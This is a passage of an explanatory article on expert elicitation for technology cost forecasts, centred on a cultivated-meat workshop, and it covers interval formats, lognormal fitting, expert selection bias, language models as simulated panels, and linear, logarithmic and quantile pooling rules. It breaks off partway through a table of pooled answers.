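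Haran and colleagues compared both formats with one that resembles the counters. They asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead. In this third format, participants divided 100% among nine temperature bands, and the researchers calculated a 90% interval from the result. These intervals contained the true temperature 88% of the time, compared with 74% for ordinary 90% intervals.

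Separate bounds also scored 74%, so here they had no advantage over the single question. But every participant used all three formats, and one format may have influenced the answers to the next. In a later experiment in the same paper, people who had used the bands first considered a wider range of temperatures when they then gave an ordinary interval.

In a second experiment, Haran and colleagues gave different people different formats for forecasting the temperature in Washington, DC. The 90% intervals derived from the bands contained the truth 74% of the time, compared with 29% for ordinary intervals. The bands greatly reduced overconfidence but didn't remove it. How the researchers divided the scale affected the width of the intervals but made no significant difference to how often they contained the truth.

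Everyone has some idea of the possible temperatures in a city, but nobody knows the full range of possible costs for cultivated meat. Evidence from health care is also less favourable to fixed ranges. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants watched simulated results of medical treatments and then stated their uncertainty. The researchers controlled what each person saw, so they could calculate the correct distribution. Percentiles and fixed ranges were about equally accurate, with some preference for counters.

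Bojke and colleagues found little experimental evidence for most other choices in an elicitation. They still recommend training experts, recording their reasons, asking for the bounds and the median separately, and letting experts revise their answers after feedback. Asking for the bounds first is a sensible precaution against anchoring on the median, but the experiments above compare question formats, so they don't measure the effect of order.

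### A comparison with cancer doctors

*A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* (Grigore, Peters and colleagues, 2016) tested two methods on British specialists in prostate cancer. A cost-effectiveness model required an estimate of how many patients with a rare complication of treatment would become paralysed, and no published study provided one. The researchers invited 27 doctors, interviewed seven and obtained complete answers from six.

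Each doctor used both methods, in random order. In one, the doctor placed 20 crosses on a chart, much like the counters above. The other was a hybrid. The doctor gave the lowest, highest and most likely values, a formula divided the range into four intervals, and the doctor then gave a probability for each. The doctor who did not finish got stuck on the chart and objected that it couldn't be done with 20 crosses.

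The six who finished found the chart slightly easier but thought the hybrid represented their beliefs slightly better, and four would choose the hybrid again. By contrast, a later study, *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus*, finds the chart harder but apparently more precise, and recommends four fixed intervals because they are easy to understand. Given their samples and tasks, neither study settles which method is better.

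After each question, Grigore and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the doctor's answer and asked whether it was accurate. All six doctors accepted every curve unchanged. Yet when the researchers averaged the doctors' distributions, the expected paralysis rate was 10% with the chart and 14% with the hybrid, so at least some doctors must have approved two different curves for the same belief. Showing people a curve can catch gross errors, but their approval is weak evidence that it is right. The difference didn't affect the decision, because the treatment was far too expensive either way.

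### Fitting a curve to three numbers

The Unjournal's *Beliefs Analysis* (2026) fits a lognormal distribution to every answer. For a median m and an 80% interval from lo to hi, it sets

μ = ln(m)

σ = (ln(hi) − ln(lo)) / 2.563

Here μ is the centre of the distribution on a logarithmic scale and σ is its spread. The number 2.563 is the width of the middle 80% of a normal distribution in standard deviations, or 1.2816 on each side of the centre. The fitted 80% interval therefore runs from m × exp(−1.2816σ) to m × exp(1.2816σ).

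The table applies this rule to four of the workshop's published answers. If the curve matched what the expert said, the last two columns would both show 10%.

| Median and stated 80% interval | σ | Fitted 80% interval | Fitted chance of a cost below the stated interval | Fitted chance of a cost above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 ($18–40) | 0.31 | $17–37 | 15% | 7% |
| $100 ($80–200) | 0.36 | $63–158 | 27% | 3% |
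| $60 ($30–90) | 0.43 | $35–104 | 5% | 17% |
| $10 ($2–100) | 1.53 | $1.41–71 | 15% | 7% |

The fit is tolerable for the $25 answer but misstates the belief behind the $100 answer. This expert thought the cost might well be double the median but was unlikely to be much below it, while the curve makes a cost below $80 about ten times as likely as one above $200. The rule fails because a lognormal distribution has only two adjustable numbers and the expert gave three. The fitted curve always passes through the median and spreads the interval by the same ratio above and below it.

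One solution is to allow a different spread on each side of the median:

σ₁ = ln(m / lo) / 1.2816 below the median

σ₂ = ln(hi / m) / 1.2816 above the median

For the $100 answer, these are 0.17 and 0.54, and the resulting curve passes through all three of the expert's points. The chance of a cost below $63 drops from 10% to less than 1%, and the chance of a cost above $158 rises from 10% to about 20%. However, the probability density, which shows how concentrated the probability is around each cost, falls abruptly at the median. The expert probably doesn't believe in this abrupt drop, but it rarely matters in practice.

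Another option is a skewed distribution with three adjustable numbers, such as the shifted log-logistic that Bistline fitted to his experts' combined answers. It too can pass through $80, $100 and $200, but only by assigning zero probability to every cost below $75. Its upper tail is also much longer, with a 99th percentile of about $800, compared with about $350 for the two-piece curve. The expert said nothing that favours either figure. If a decision depends on very high or very low costs, the analyst should ask the expert about them directly.

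The best remedy is to go back to the expert and ask whether a cost above $100 is really as likely as one below it. The Unjournal's *Cultivated Meat Workshop* page did specify a median, but some people asked for a median give the most likely value instead, and the two can be far apart in a skewed distribution. For example, a lognormal distribution with 10th and 90th percentiles at $80 and $200 has its peak at $111 and its median at $126. If the expert meant that $100 was the most likely cost, an ordinary lognormal would fit fairly well after all, with a median about a quarter higher than the recorded one.

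### Checking the reasons

Written reasons let an analyst check how the expert reached a number. One of the workshop's published answers includes a formula for the cost of growth medium. The respondent assumed that medium would cost $0.50 per litre and that each litre harvested would yield 67.5 grams of cells after losses. The respondent also assumed that workers would harvest half the tank every day for a month and top it up with fresh medium.

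For each litre of tank volume, this process uses one litre of medium at the start and half a litre at each of 29 refills. That makes 15.5 litres, which cost $7.75. The formula divides this cost by 67.5 grams times 30 days, or 2,025 grams, which gives $3.83 per kilogram of meat.

However, the 2,025-gram yield assumes that workers harvest the whole tank every day. If they take half the tank on 29 days and empty it on the last, they harvest only 15.5 litres, which contain about 1,046 grams of cells. The medium therefore costs about $7.41 per kilogram, nearly twice as much. Dividing $0.50 by 0.0675 kilograms gives the same figure.

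The mistake, which only the formula reveals, carries through to the main forecast. The respondent used the $3.83 to reach a median total cost of $8 per kilogram, with an 80% interval from $4 to $12. With the corrected figure, the same steps give about $15, above the whole interval. An analyst should ask for a new answer instead of correcting the old one, because the respondent might also revise other assumptions after seeing the mistake.

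Even brief reasons can be useful. Another respondent expected to need 20 litres of medium per kilogram at €0.30 per litre, or €6 per kilogram. This agrees with that person's separate answer of $6 per kilogram for medium, if a euro is worth roughly a dollar. The respondent who gave a range from $2 to $100 described the estimate as "largely based on 'vibes'", which is consistent with the width of the range.

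The respondent who gave $100 listed the cost of growth medium as the first reason. But their answers for medium and growth factors, as The Unjournal stored them, add up to only $14 per kilogram. An interviewer would have asked what made up the other $86. It may be equipment, low productivity or the scaffolds that structured products need, and knowing which would help a funder see what research could lower the cost.

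### Problems with the workshop form

The Unjournal collected answers through an online form, which took far less effort than interviewing each participant for three hours. But nobody was there to notice when a participant skipped or misunderstood a question.

Three of the 15 genuine submissions had every probability slider at exactly 50%. The Unjournal concluded that these people had probably never moved the sliders, so it excludes their submissions by default. It later changed the form so that an untouched slider records nothing. This prevents accidental answers but could lose real ones, because someone who believes the probability is 50% has no reason to move a slider that already shows it. At least one respondent did mean 50% for the use of hydrolysates, explaining that cheap purified amino acids seemed equally likely. An empty box, or a slider with no marker until the participant clicks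 on it, would avoid both problems.

A slider's starting position can also act as an anchor. The March version of the form shows 30% beside the question comparing cultivated meat with corporate campaigns, 80% beside the one on food-grade media, and 40% beside the one on custom bioreactors. These appear to be the sliders' starting positions. If so, participants saw a suggested answer before giving their own.

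The form also asked for the cost at the end of 2027, but the question was far down the page and nobody answered it. A near-term question is valuable because analysts can check the answers within two years, long before they can check a forecast for 2036. But there may be no large-scale plants by the end of 2027, so answers to a question about the price of growth medium would have been easier to check. That question should also have been near the top of the form.

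Every question was optional, and one respondent gave a median of $1 per kilogram with no range. To include this answer in the analysis, The Unjournal assigns it a σ of 1.0, which gives an 80% interval from $0.28 to $3.60. Users can set σ anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8, so the interval can be as narrow as $0.68 to $1.47 or as wide as $0.10 to $10. If the analyst can't get an interval by asking again, it would be more honest to report the median alone than to treat an invented range as the expert's belief.

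The form could have prevented some of these problems by asking for the two bounds before the median, then showing participants the fitted curve and the probabilities it implies before they submitted their answers. Training would probably have helped too. Of the nine people whose answers The Unjournal published, four said they had never had calibration training, two were unsure, and three did not say.

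## Who is asked, and how that shifts the answers

The same well-defined question can get different answers from different experts. Experts differ in what they know, what they stand to gain from a high or low figure, and how much uncertainty they express.

### What counts as expertise

Forecasting a technology's cost takes skill with probabilities and knowledge of the technology, its markets and the relevant policy. Few people have all of these. A bioprocess engineer may know what limits cell density in cultivated meat production but not how long a food regulator takes to approve a product. According to The Unjournal's workshop summary, approval in the European Union typically takes two to four years per application, and Italy and three American states have banned the production or sale of cultivated meat. Such rules affect where and how soon companies can build large plants.

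Knowing the biology doesn't make someone good at estimating probabilities. The workshop form asked how likely various methods were to bring down the cost of growth factors by 2036, including growing the proteins in plants. In The Unjournal's published answers, the bioprocess engineer Aleksandra Fuchs gave the plant method a 100% chance and Elliot Swartz of GFI gave it 10%. Fuchs may only have meant "very likely", but a cost model would treat 100% as a certainty, with no allowance for setbacks over ten years.

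Working closely on a subject can also make people more optimistic about it. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* reports forecasts of whether repeated laboratory experiments would give the original results. Researchers gave a probability of at least 75% in 63% of forecasts within their own speciality and in 51% of those outside it. Their errors were also slightly larger within their speciality, though this difference could be due to chance.

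*Past speculations of the future*, a review of health technology forecasts, cites a similar result from German and Austrian Delphi studies, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. Participants who rated their own knowledge highest were more optimistic than those who rated it somewhat lower. But the review also cites research in which accuracy improved with expertise, so replacing specialists with outsiders would be a mistake.

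Another option is to combine technical experts with people who understand adoption and public policy, and to go back and forth between the two groups. The researchers who proposed this ran a pilot study in which some forecasters were briefed on policy, economic and social factors that could shape a technology's future. These forecasters gave wider intervals than those who had no help. Wider intervals are an improvement only if the original ones were too narrow, but experts' intervals usually are, so the result is encouraging. However, the pilot tested only the briefings, not the full exchange between the two groups.

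### When the best-informed people have a stake

The people who know most about production costs often work for companies, promote the technology or fund it. Company staff have seen real invoices and failed batches, but their employers need investors. GFI, which has used supplier quotes to challenge Humbird's amino acid prices, exists to promote alternatives to conventional meat. Some have more than one role. Natalie Rubio, who took part in the workshop, is a researcher at Tufts University and co-founded the company Deco Labs.

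Analysts can't easily adjust for these interests, because they often can't tell whether an interest would raise or lower a forecast. A company looking for investors benefits from a low cost forecast. But an advocate may gain most from a cost that seems achievable only with more funding, since donors have little reason to give if they think cultivated meat will become cheap anyway. A researcher has reason to stress the obstacle that their own work addresses. Forecasts can be biased without anyone being dishonest, since people who spend years on a technology probably believed in it to begin with.

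The workshop's answers show no simple pattern. Stefano Lattanzi, who runs the company Bruno Cell, gave the highest cost estimate, $100 per kilogram, while another industry respondent gave $20. The two GFI analysts gave $25 and $60.

Fuchs, who works on hydrolysates (cheap protein digests), gave the lowest estimate of growth medium cost, at $1 per kilogram of meat. The other five estimates ranged from $4 to $28. Fuchs may know something the others don't, or may be too hopeful about a favoured method. According to The Unjournal's summary, the $1 estimate is also conditional on hydrolysates succeeding at scale. Fuchs gave only a 50% chance that most cultivated meat would use them by 2036, so the estimate describes a favourable case, not an overall expectation.

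Respondents' interests matter even more for questions about funding. One question was how likely $100,000 spent on cultivated meat would be to help animals more than proven alternatives would. Lattanzi, who heads a cultivated-meat company, put the probability at 92%, while the other industry respondent put it at 15%. A donor who reads Lattanzi's answer should know about that position.

Leaving out everyone with a stake would remove most of the practical knowledge, so it is better to record each expert's interests, ask for reasons others can check, and invite people whose interests differ, such as equipment suppliers and former employees. The Unjournal let respondents use pseudonyms, and readers know the second industry respondent only as "PersonABC". Pseudonyms may make respondents more candid, but they also hide respondents' interests.

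### How energy experts' answers differ

*Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) measures how the answers vary with the experts' background and the way researchers question them. The figures here come from the preprint, which covers 19 elicitations with 215 experts. Nemet and colleagues had to drop three of these from the analysis, and the published abstract gives 16 elicitations and 169 experts.

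The experts had estimated the 2030 costs of solar power, nuclear power, biofuels, bioelectricity and carbon capture. Nemet and colleagues converted the estimates to 2010 dollars per kilowatt-hour and checked blank or implausible entries with the original researchers. To compare confidence across technologies, they divided the width of each expert's 80% interval by the median:

Uncertainty range = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) / 50th percentile

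Zhuoran Du's answer of $50 per kilogram of cultivated meat, with an interval from $30 to $80, has an uncertainty range of 1.0, which is the width of the interval divided by the answer. The average in the energy data is 0.87. Because the units cancel out, a nuclear estimate that covers only construction can be compared with a solar estimate that covers almost all costs.

The main regression uses 678 sets of percentiles, since many experts gave several for different variants of a technology or different research budgets. In simplified form, it is:

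ln(uncertainty range) = α + β × (in person) + technology + sector + region + research budget + expert effect + error

"In person" is 1 for a face-to-face interview and 0 for an online or postal survey. The expert effect accounts for some people giving wide ranges whatever the question. The estimate of β is 0.286, so ranges from interviews are on average 33% wider (e^0.286 ≈ 1.33) when the other variables are the same. The table gives the main results.

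| Comparison | Difference in uncertainty range |
|---|---|
| In person, compared with online or by mail | 33% wider |
| Academics, compared with the private sector | 12% wider |
| Public sector, compared with the private sector | 6.5% wider (not statistically significant) |
| European experts, compared with American experts | 12% narrower |
| Nuclear, bioelectricity and biofuels, compared with solar | 17–19% wider |
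| Carbon capture, compared with solar | 63% wider |
| High research budget, compared with low | No clear difference |

The interview effect is positive for all five technologies, though for bioelectricity it is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between regions comes mainly from biofuels. Together, the variables explain about 23% of the variation in the logged ranges.

The two versions of the paper differ on how research budgets affect experts' confidence. The preprint reports no overall effect, though experts gave wider ranges for solar and narrower ones for biofuels as budgets rose. In the published abstract, Nemet and colleagues conclude that higher spending increases experts' uncertainty.

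Interviews widened the ranges mainly at the low end. People who answered in person gave lower 10th percentiles for solar, nuclear and biofuels, while the 90th percentiles showed no consistent change. An interviewer's questions may prompt experts to consider breakthroughs they had overlooked, as Bistline's did in one gas turbine session. The size of the difference somewhat surprised Nemet and colleagues, because the online surveys had trained experts about overconfidence and shown them graphs of their answers.

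Part of the effect may come from the formula, which divides the width of the interval by the median. An interval from $40 to $80 gives an uncertainty range of 0.80 if the median is $50, but 0.67 if it is $60. In-person medians were lower for solar and biofuels, which makes those uncertainty ranges larger even where the intervals are equally wide in dollars.

Sector and region also affected the 10th percentile, but in different directions for different technologies. Academics were more optimistic than people in industry about the best case for nuclear power and carbon capture, and more pessimistic about biofuels. Higher research budgets lowered the 10th percentile for every technology except carbon capture, which had only 18 observations. Nemet and colleagues had already adjusted inconsistent answers so that a larger budget never went with higher costs, so the direction of this result was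 built into the data.

### Why a difference between groups doesn't show who is right

Nobody can yet compare these forecasts with costs in 2030, so it is unclear whether academics' wider ranges are better calibrated or people in industry give narrower ranges because they know more. Experts are usually overconfident, which is some reason to favour the wider ranges, but this isn't enough to work out how much wider they should be.

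Nobody assigned the experts to formats at random, so people who agree to a long interview may already have thought about more ways a technology could develop. Nemet and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest an experiment to test it. They also warn against choosing Americans and academics just to get wider ranges, and recommend a broad mix of experts instead.

With that caution, the energy results give some reason to doubt the ranges from the cultivated-meat workshop, which used an online form. Of the seven public answers that include an interval, six have uncertainty ranges between 0.75 and 1.2, and one has a range of 9.8. Most are therefore close to the energy average of 0.87, even though no large cultivated-meat plant exists, while solar panels and nuclear reactors were already in commercial use. An interviewer might have drawn out wider ranges, particularly at the low end.

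### The cultivated-meat panel

The Unjournal reports 24 workshop participants, but its published list has 21 names, including the two organisers. One person on the list sent apologies, and another, Andrew Stout of Tufts, contributed only in writing. The table leaves out the organisers and groups the other 19 people, including Stout and the person who sent apologies, by main affiliation. It also shows how many have a public answer that readers can match to them.

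| Group | On the list | With an identifiable public answer | Median cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 9 | 3 | $8, $10 (one gave no total) |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 2 | $25, $60 |
| Cultivated-meat companies | 4 | 1 | $100 |
| Consultants | 2 | 0 | None |

Three more public answers don't match a name on the list: Du's $50, PersonABC's $20 and a pseudonymous $1. The academics gave lower costs than the nonprofit analysts, but each group has only two answers, so the difference could easily be chance. In its analysis, The Unjournal counts the GFI analysts as researchers, which would hide any difference between academics and advocates.

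The list of experts includes people who grow cells, design processes, advise on regulation and study forecasting. It has no investors, although the 2036 cost depends partly on whether anyone funds a large plant. It also doesn't include Humbird, Pasitka or anyone from Vow, which runs the largest existing plant. The organisers had asked for more people with hands-on production experience, but these people may be the busiest and the most restricted in what they can share.

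Experts also select themselves, which can shift the results even if every answer is honest. Suppose ten engineers expect a cost of $15 and ten expect $60, so the average is $37.50. Six of the optimists reply, but only two of the pessimists do, because the others have left the field or ignore the invitation. The average of the replies is about $26. Inviting more people in the same way wouldn't help, because optimists would still be more likely to reply.

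The bias could also go in the opposite direction if sceptics are more eager to take part because they want to correct what they see as hype. To check which way it goes, analysts can record who declined and ask them for a single number, or approach people who have left the industry. The Unjournal's public pages don't show how many people it invited or why some participants gave no answer.

Analysts who judge expertise partly by people's answers may end up removing unusual views. For example, one anonymous respondent based an estimate on the current price of chicken in their country and gave a very wide interval. The Unjournal marked this person as a non-expert whose answer users can exclude. That decision seems reasonable, but a rule set in advance, such as requiring work experience in the field, would avoid this risk.

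### Language models as simulated experts

Human panels are slow and expensive. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as simulated experts. They give a model a short description of an expert to imitate, called a persona, ask it for an estimate, and repeat the process with other personas.

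Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, simulated an expert panel on Germany's energy transition. One AI model played all five members, including a specialist in technology costs. Ross and Ross instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but also required a single consensus on every item. They present the work as a proof of concept.

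Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy more directly. They showed panels of five personas the results of other AI agents, then asked them to estimate how often a given agent had succeeded at cybersecurity tasks. The average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points with two leading commercial models. The task was easier than forecasting a new technology's cost, because the panels saw many closely related results.

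They also repeated human elicitations, including one that had asked two panels of security specialists how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with AI help. The estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two panels differed from each other by almost 17.

The models matched the experts less closely on a study in which 22 specialists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 with strong warming, the models' medians were about 65 millimetres, while the specialists' median was 120. The answers differed even though the study was public before the models were trained and its results may have been in their training data. Agreement with experts doesn't establish accuracy, since the experts could be wrong.

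Language models are overconfident too. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs whose answers the researchers could calculate. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but more time to reason didn't consistently help. The researchers corrected most of the overconfidence by widening the intervals according to the models' errors on similar questions. An analyst can't do this directly for the cost of a new technology, because there are no similar questions with known answers.

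### Why many personas are not many experts

Giving a language model a persona changes its instructions but adds little information. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) gave 2,368 economist personas to OpenAI's GPT-4o and had each one answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The median forecasts were about as accurate as the human panel's, but the personas' forecasts varied much less. For the next year's inflation, the typical standard deviation was 0.04 percentage points among the personas and 0.24 among the humans. Removing the personas changed the average error by only 0.01 percentage points.

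Lorenz and Fritz found something similar in a study of ransomware. First-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the simulated discussion, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. An analyst who took the personas' close agreement as a sign of certainty would be badly misled.

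More detailed personas can do better. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) describes personas built from a company's data and its chief financial officer's past survey answers. The personas' forecasts tracked that officer's later answers, and more information improved the match. This works because the persona includes new facts about the person. Cost elicitations rarely have a series of past answers from each expert, and predicting an expert's answer is different from predicting the cost.

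Asking the same language model a question many times and averaging its answers improves accuracy only slightly. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 freely available models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%, because most of the error on a question was the same every time. Thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and having copies of a model debate didn't remove the shared error.

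Using models from different companies adds some variety, but less than the number of companies suggests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, 0 or 1, which is the same for every model. This shared term accounts for part of the 0.77, so the comparison with humans is fair only if the human errors were measured in the same way.

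Mixed groups of models can still forecast well. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites a test in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, although the test's 31 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The stronger models released since most of these tests may well be more accurate, but their errors may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

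Disagreement among simulated experts may not be useful either. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares several models with six human specialists in a security survey. The models rarely agreed with one another or with the humans, and they gave inconsistent answers when asked again, so the variety in their answers seemed to reflect noise more than different kinds of knowledge.

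For cultivated meat, a model can draw on Humbird's and Pasitka's published analyses, but not on what company staff discussed off the record at the workshop. Such unpublished knowledge is one of the main reasons to consult experts. Future models may also learn from the workshop's public answers, so a simulated panel could partly repeat what Swartz and Lattanzi wrote.

Simulated experts may be more useful for testing a questionnaire before humans see it. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz noticed that the models' estimates of ransom payments were too low. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, although the question was about the size of a payment once a victim pays. After Lorenz and Fritz made the wording explicit, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human medians. Testing The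 Unjournal's form this way before anyone answered it might have revealed that it was unclear about whether to weight plants by output.

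## Averaging the experts' distributions

A cost model usually needs one probability distribution for each uncertain input, but an elicitation produces one per expert, so analysts combine them, a step called pooling. Several pooling rules exist, and when experts disagree as much as the cultivated-meat respondents did, the choice of rule can change the pooled probability of a very low cost more than a hundredfold. The examples below give every expert equal weight, although the rules also work with unequal weights. The individual answers are worth publishing too, because pooling can hide disagreement that readers should know about.

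### Three ways to average

Suppose two engineers each give a lognormal distribution for the cost of the same product. The optimist's median is $15 per kilogram, with an 80% interval from $10 to $22.50. The pessimist's median is $60, with an 80% interval from $40 to $90.

**The linear pool** averages probabilities. For each cost x, it takes the experts' probabilities that the true cost is at or below x and averages them:

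F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

Here Fᵢ is the cumulative distribution of expert i, and the weights wᵢ add up to one. Drawing a cost from the pooled distribution is the same as picking expert i with probability wᵢ and then drawing a cost from that expert's distribution. For the two engineers, the pooled median is $30 and the 80% interval runs from $11.50 to $78. But the pooled distribution has two peaks, one for each engineer, and $30 lies in the dip between them. Each engineer puts the chance of a cost between $25 and $36 at 5%, so the pooled chance is also 5%.

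**The logarithmic pool** multiplies the experts' probability densities instead, after raising each to the power of its weight:

f(x) = k × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ

The constant k rescales the result so that the total probability is one. A cost gets a high density only if no expert finds it very implausible, so the pool concentrates probability between the experts' estimates. For the two engineers, the pooled distribution has a single peak, a median of $30 and an interval from $20 to $45. It gives a 44% chance that the cost is between $25 and $36, a range that both engineers thought unlikely.

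**Quantile averaging** averages the experts' costs at each percentile. If Qᵢ(p) is the cost that expert i gives for percentile p, then:

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p)

Averaging the engineers' medians of $15 and $60 in dollars gives a pooled median of $37.50. For costs, averaging the logarithms often makes more sense, because it treats equal ratios alike, as the lognormal distribution does. The pooled median is then the geometric mean, $30. Averaging the bounds the same way gives $20 and $45.

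On the log scale, quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool give the same distribution in this example because the engineers are equally sure of their estimates. The two results differ if the pessimist becomes less sure and widens the interval to $30–120.

| Rule | Equally sure | Pessimist less sure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | $30 ($11.50–78) | $25 ($11.50–95) |
| Logarithmic pool | $30 ($20–45) | $21 ($13–35) |
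| Quantile averaging, log scale | $30 ($20–45) | $30 ($17–52) |

The logarithmic pool moves towards the optimist, even though both engineers have equal weight. If the experts' distributions are lognormal, the log of the pool's median is an average of their log medians, each counted in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the expert's spread on the log scale. An expert who halves the width of their interval therefore quadruples their influence. This is desirable if confident experts know more, but otherwise it rewards overconfidence.

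### What each rule preserves

The linear pool preserves every outcome to which any expert gives some probability. If one expert in ten gives a 30% chance of a cost below $5 and the others give none, the pool gives 3%. It also preserves separate peaks, which may reflect distinct ways the technology could develop, depending, for example, on whether cells can grow without purchased growth factors.

Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* that averaging the quantiles of normal distributions always gives another normal distribution. The same is true of any family whose members differ only in their centre and width. Lognormal distributions are normal on the log scale, so averaging quantiles on that scale gives another lognormal, however far apart the experts are. Keeping the lognormal shape is an advantage if costs really are lognormal,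 but if the analyst chose it only for convenience, the rule preserves an assumption that none of the experts made.

Quantile averaging also thins the tails. Suppose one expert thinks the cost can't be below $2 and another thinks it can't be below $10. If their quantiles are averaged in dollars, the pooled distribution starts at $6, so it rules out costs that the first expert considered possible.

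The logarithmic pool lets any expert veto a range of costs. Because it multiplies the experts' densities, if one expert assigns zero probability to costs below $10, the pooled distribution does too, however likely the others think those costs are. A lognormal density is never zero at a positive cost, but it can be small enough to have almost the same effect.

In return, the logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the experts' views are pooled before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose one engineer sees a 20% chance that the cost will be below $25 and another sees an 80% chance. A pilot plant then reports a result that is four times as likely if the cost will be below $25 as if it will be higher. The analyst could pool the two views and then update on the result, or have each engineer update first and then pool, and the final probability would be the same.

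With the linear pool, the result depends on whether pooling comes before or after updating on the evidence. Pooling first gives 50%, which the evidence raises to 80%. If the engineers update first, they reach 50% and 94%, which average 72%. With the logarithmic pool, both orders give 80%. The evidence multiplies every expert's density by the same factor, and because the weights add up to one, it multiplies the pooled density by that factor too.

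Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian. The Unjournal says the logarithmic pool has this property if respondents are independent, but the argument above doesn't require independence, only that the experts agree on how strongly the evidence favours each cost.

### Why no rule has every desirable property

The logarithmic pool can change a probability that all the experts agree on. Suppose two engineers both give a 50% chance of a cost below $25. One gives 40% to the range from $25 to $50 and 10% to higher costs, and the other reverses those two figures. For each range, the pool multiplies the two engineers' probabilities and takes the square root, which gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. These add up to 0.9, so rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the chance of a cost below $25 from 50% to 56%. If the analyst had asked only whether the cost would be above or below $25, the pool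 would have given 50%.

The linear pool's probability for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a theorem by Dietrich and List that only linear pools both have this property and keep any probability on which all the experts agree. But Madansky showed in 1964 that the linear pool isn't externally Bayesian, meaning that updating the pooled distribution on new evidence can give a different result from pooling the experts' updated distributions. An analyst who wants both properties would have to give one expert all the weight, which defeats the purpose of pooling. Quantile averaging generally has neither property.

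Which failure matters more depends on how the analyst will use the result. If a funder will keep updating the pooled distribution as results come in from pilot plants, consistency under new evidence is valuable. If the funder wants the probability that the cost will fall below one threshold, it would be odd for that probability to depend on how the experts divided up the costs above it. Experts' estimates for new technologies are often far apart, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* also cites work from 1981 that found the linear pool unsatisfactory in such cases, even for simple normal distributions.

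### When a linear pool is too wide

Analysts can check a pooled distribution by asking whether it is as wide as its likely error. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, give the variance of a linear pool. With equal weights, it is:

Pooled variance = S + D

S is the average of the experts' own variances, and D measures their disagreement, as the average squared distance of their means from the group's mean. Disagreement therefore makes the pool wider, which seems sensible. But averaging also cancels some of the experts' errors, so the centre of the pool tends to be closer to the truth than the experts are. For any true value X:

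Average of the experts' squared errors = (X − group mean)² + D

Let S be the average variance of the experts' distributions and D their disagreement, measured as the variance of their means. The variance of the linear pool is S + D. If the experts are calibrated, their squared errors average S over many questions, so the group mean's squared error averages S − D. The pool is therefore too wide, with an excess variance of 2D.

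For example, suppose two experts' means are $43 and $57, and each states a standard deviation of $10. S is 100 and D is 49, so the pooled distribution has a standard deviation of about $12. If the experts are calibrated on questions like this one, the group mean typically differs from the true value by only about $7.

If the experts are overconfident, and their typical error is about $14 instead of the $10 they state, their squared errors average about 198, so the group mean's squared error averages 149. This equals the pooled variance, so the linear pool's spread is about right. If errors are normally distributed, the 80% intervals of experts this overconfident contain the truth about 64% of the time. In the comparison that Mandelkern cites, 80% intervals contained the truth less often than that, even when people gave each bound separately.

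Wang and colleagues report that Hora found the same pattern in 2004, in theory and in data. A linear pool can be better calibrated than its members when they are overconfident. The correction comes entirely from disagreement among the experts, so if overconfident experts hold similar views, D is small and the pool remains overconfident.

Quantile averaging leaves out this extra width. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2013) shows that the two rules give the same mean, but quantile averaging always gives a lower variance. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends this result to other measures of spread, with rare exceptions.

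### Pooling the seven cultivated-meat answers

The Unjournal published seven answers with intervals for the cost in 2036. The table labels them A to G and gives the spread σ of each lognormal fit. Its last column shows how much influence each answer has on the median of a logarithmic pool with equal weights.

| Answer | Median per kg | 80% interval | σ | Influence in the logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
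| A | $50 | $30–80 | 0.38 | 14% |
| B | $25 | $18–40 | 0.31 | 21% |
| C | $100 | $80–200 | 0.36 | 16% |
| D | $60 | $30–90 | 0.43 | 11% |
| E | $10 | $2–100 | 1.53 | 1% |
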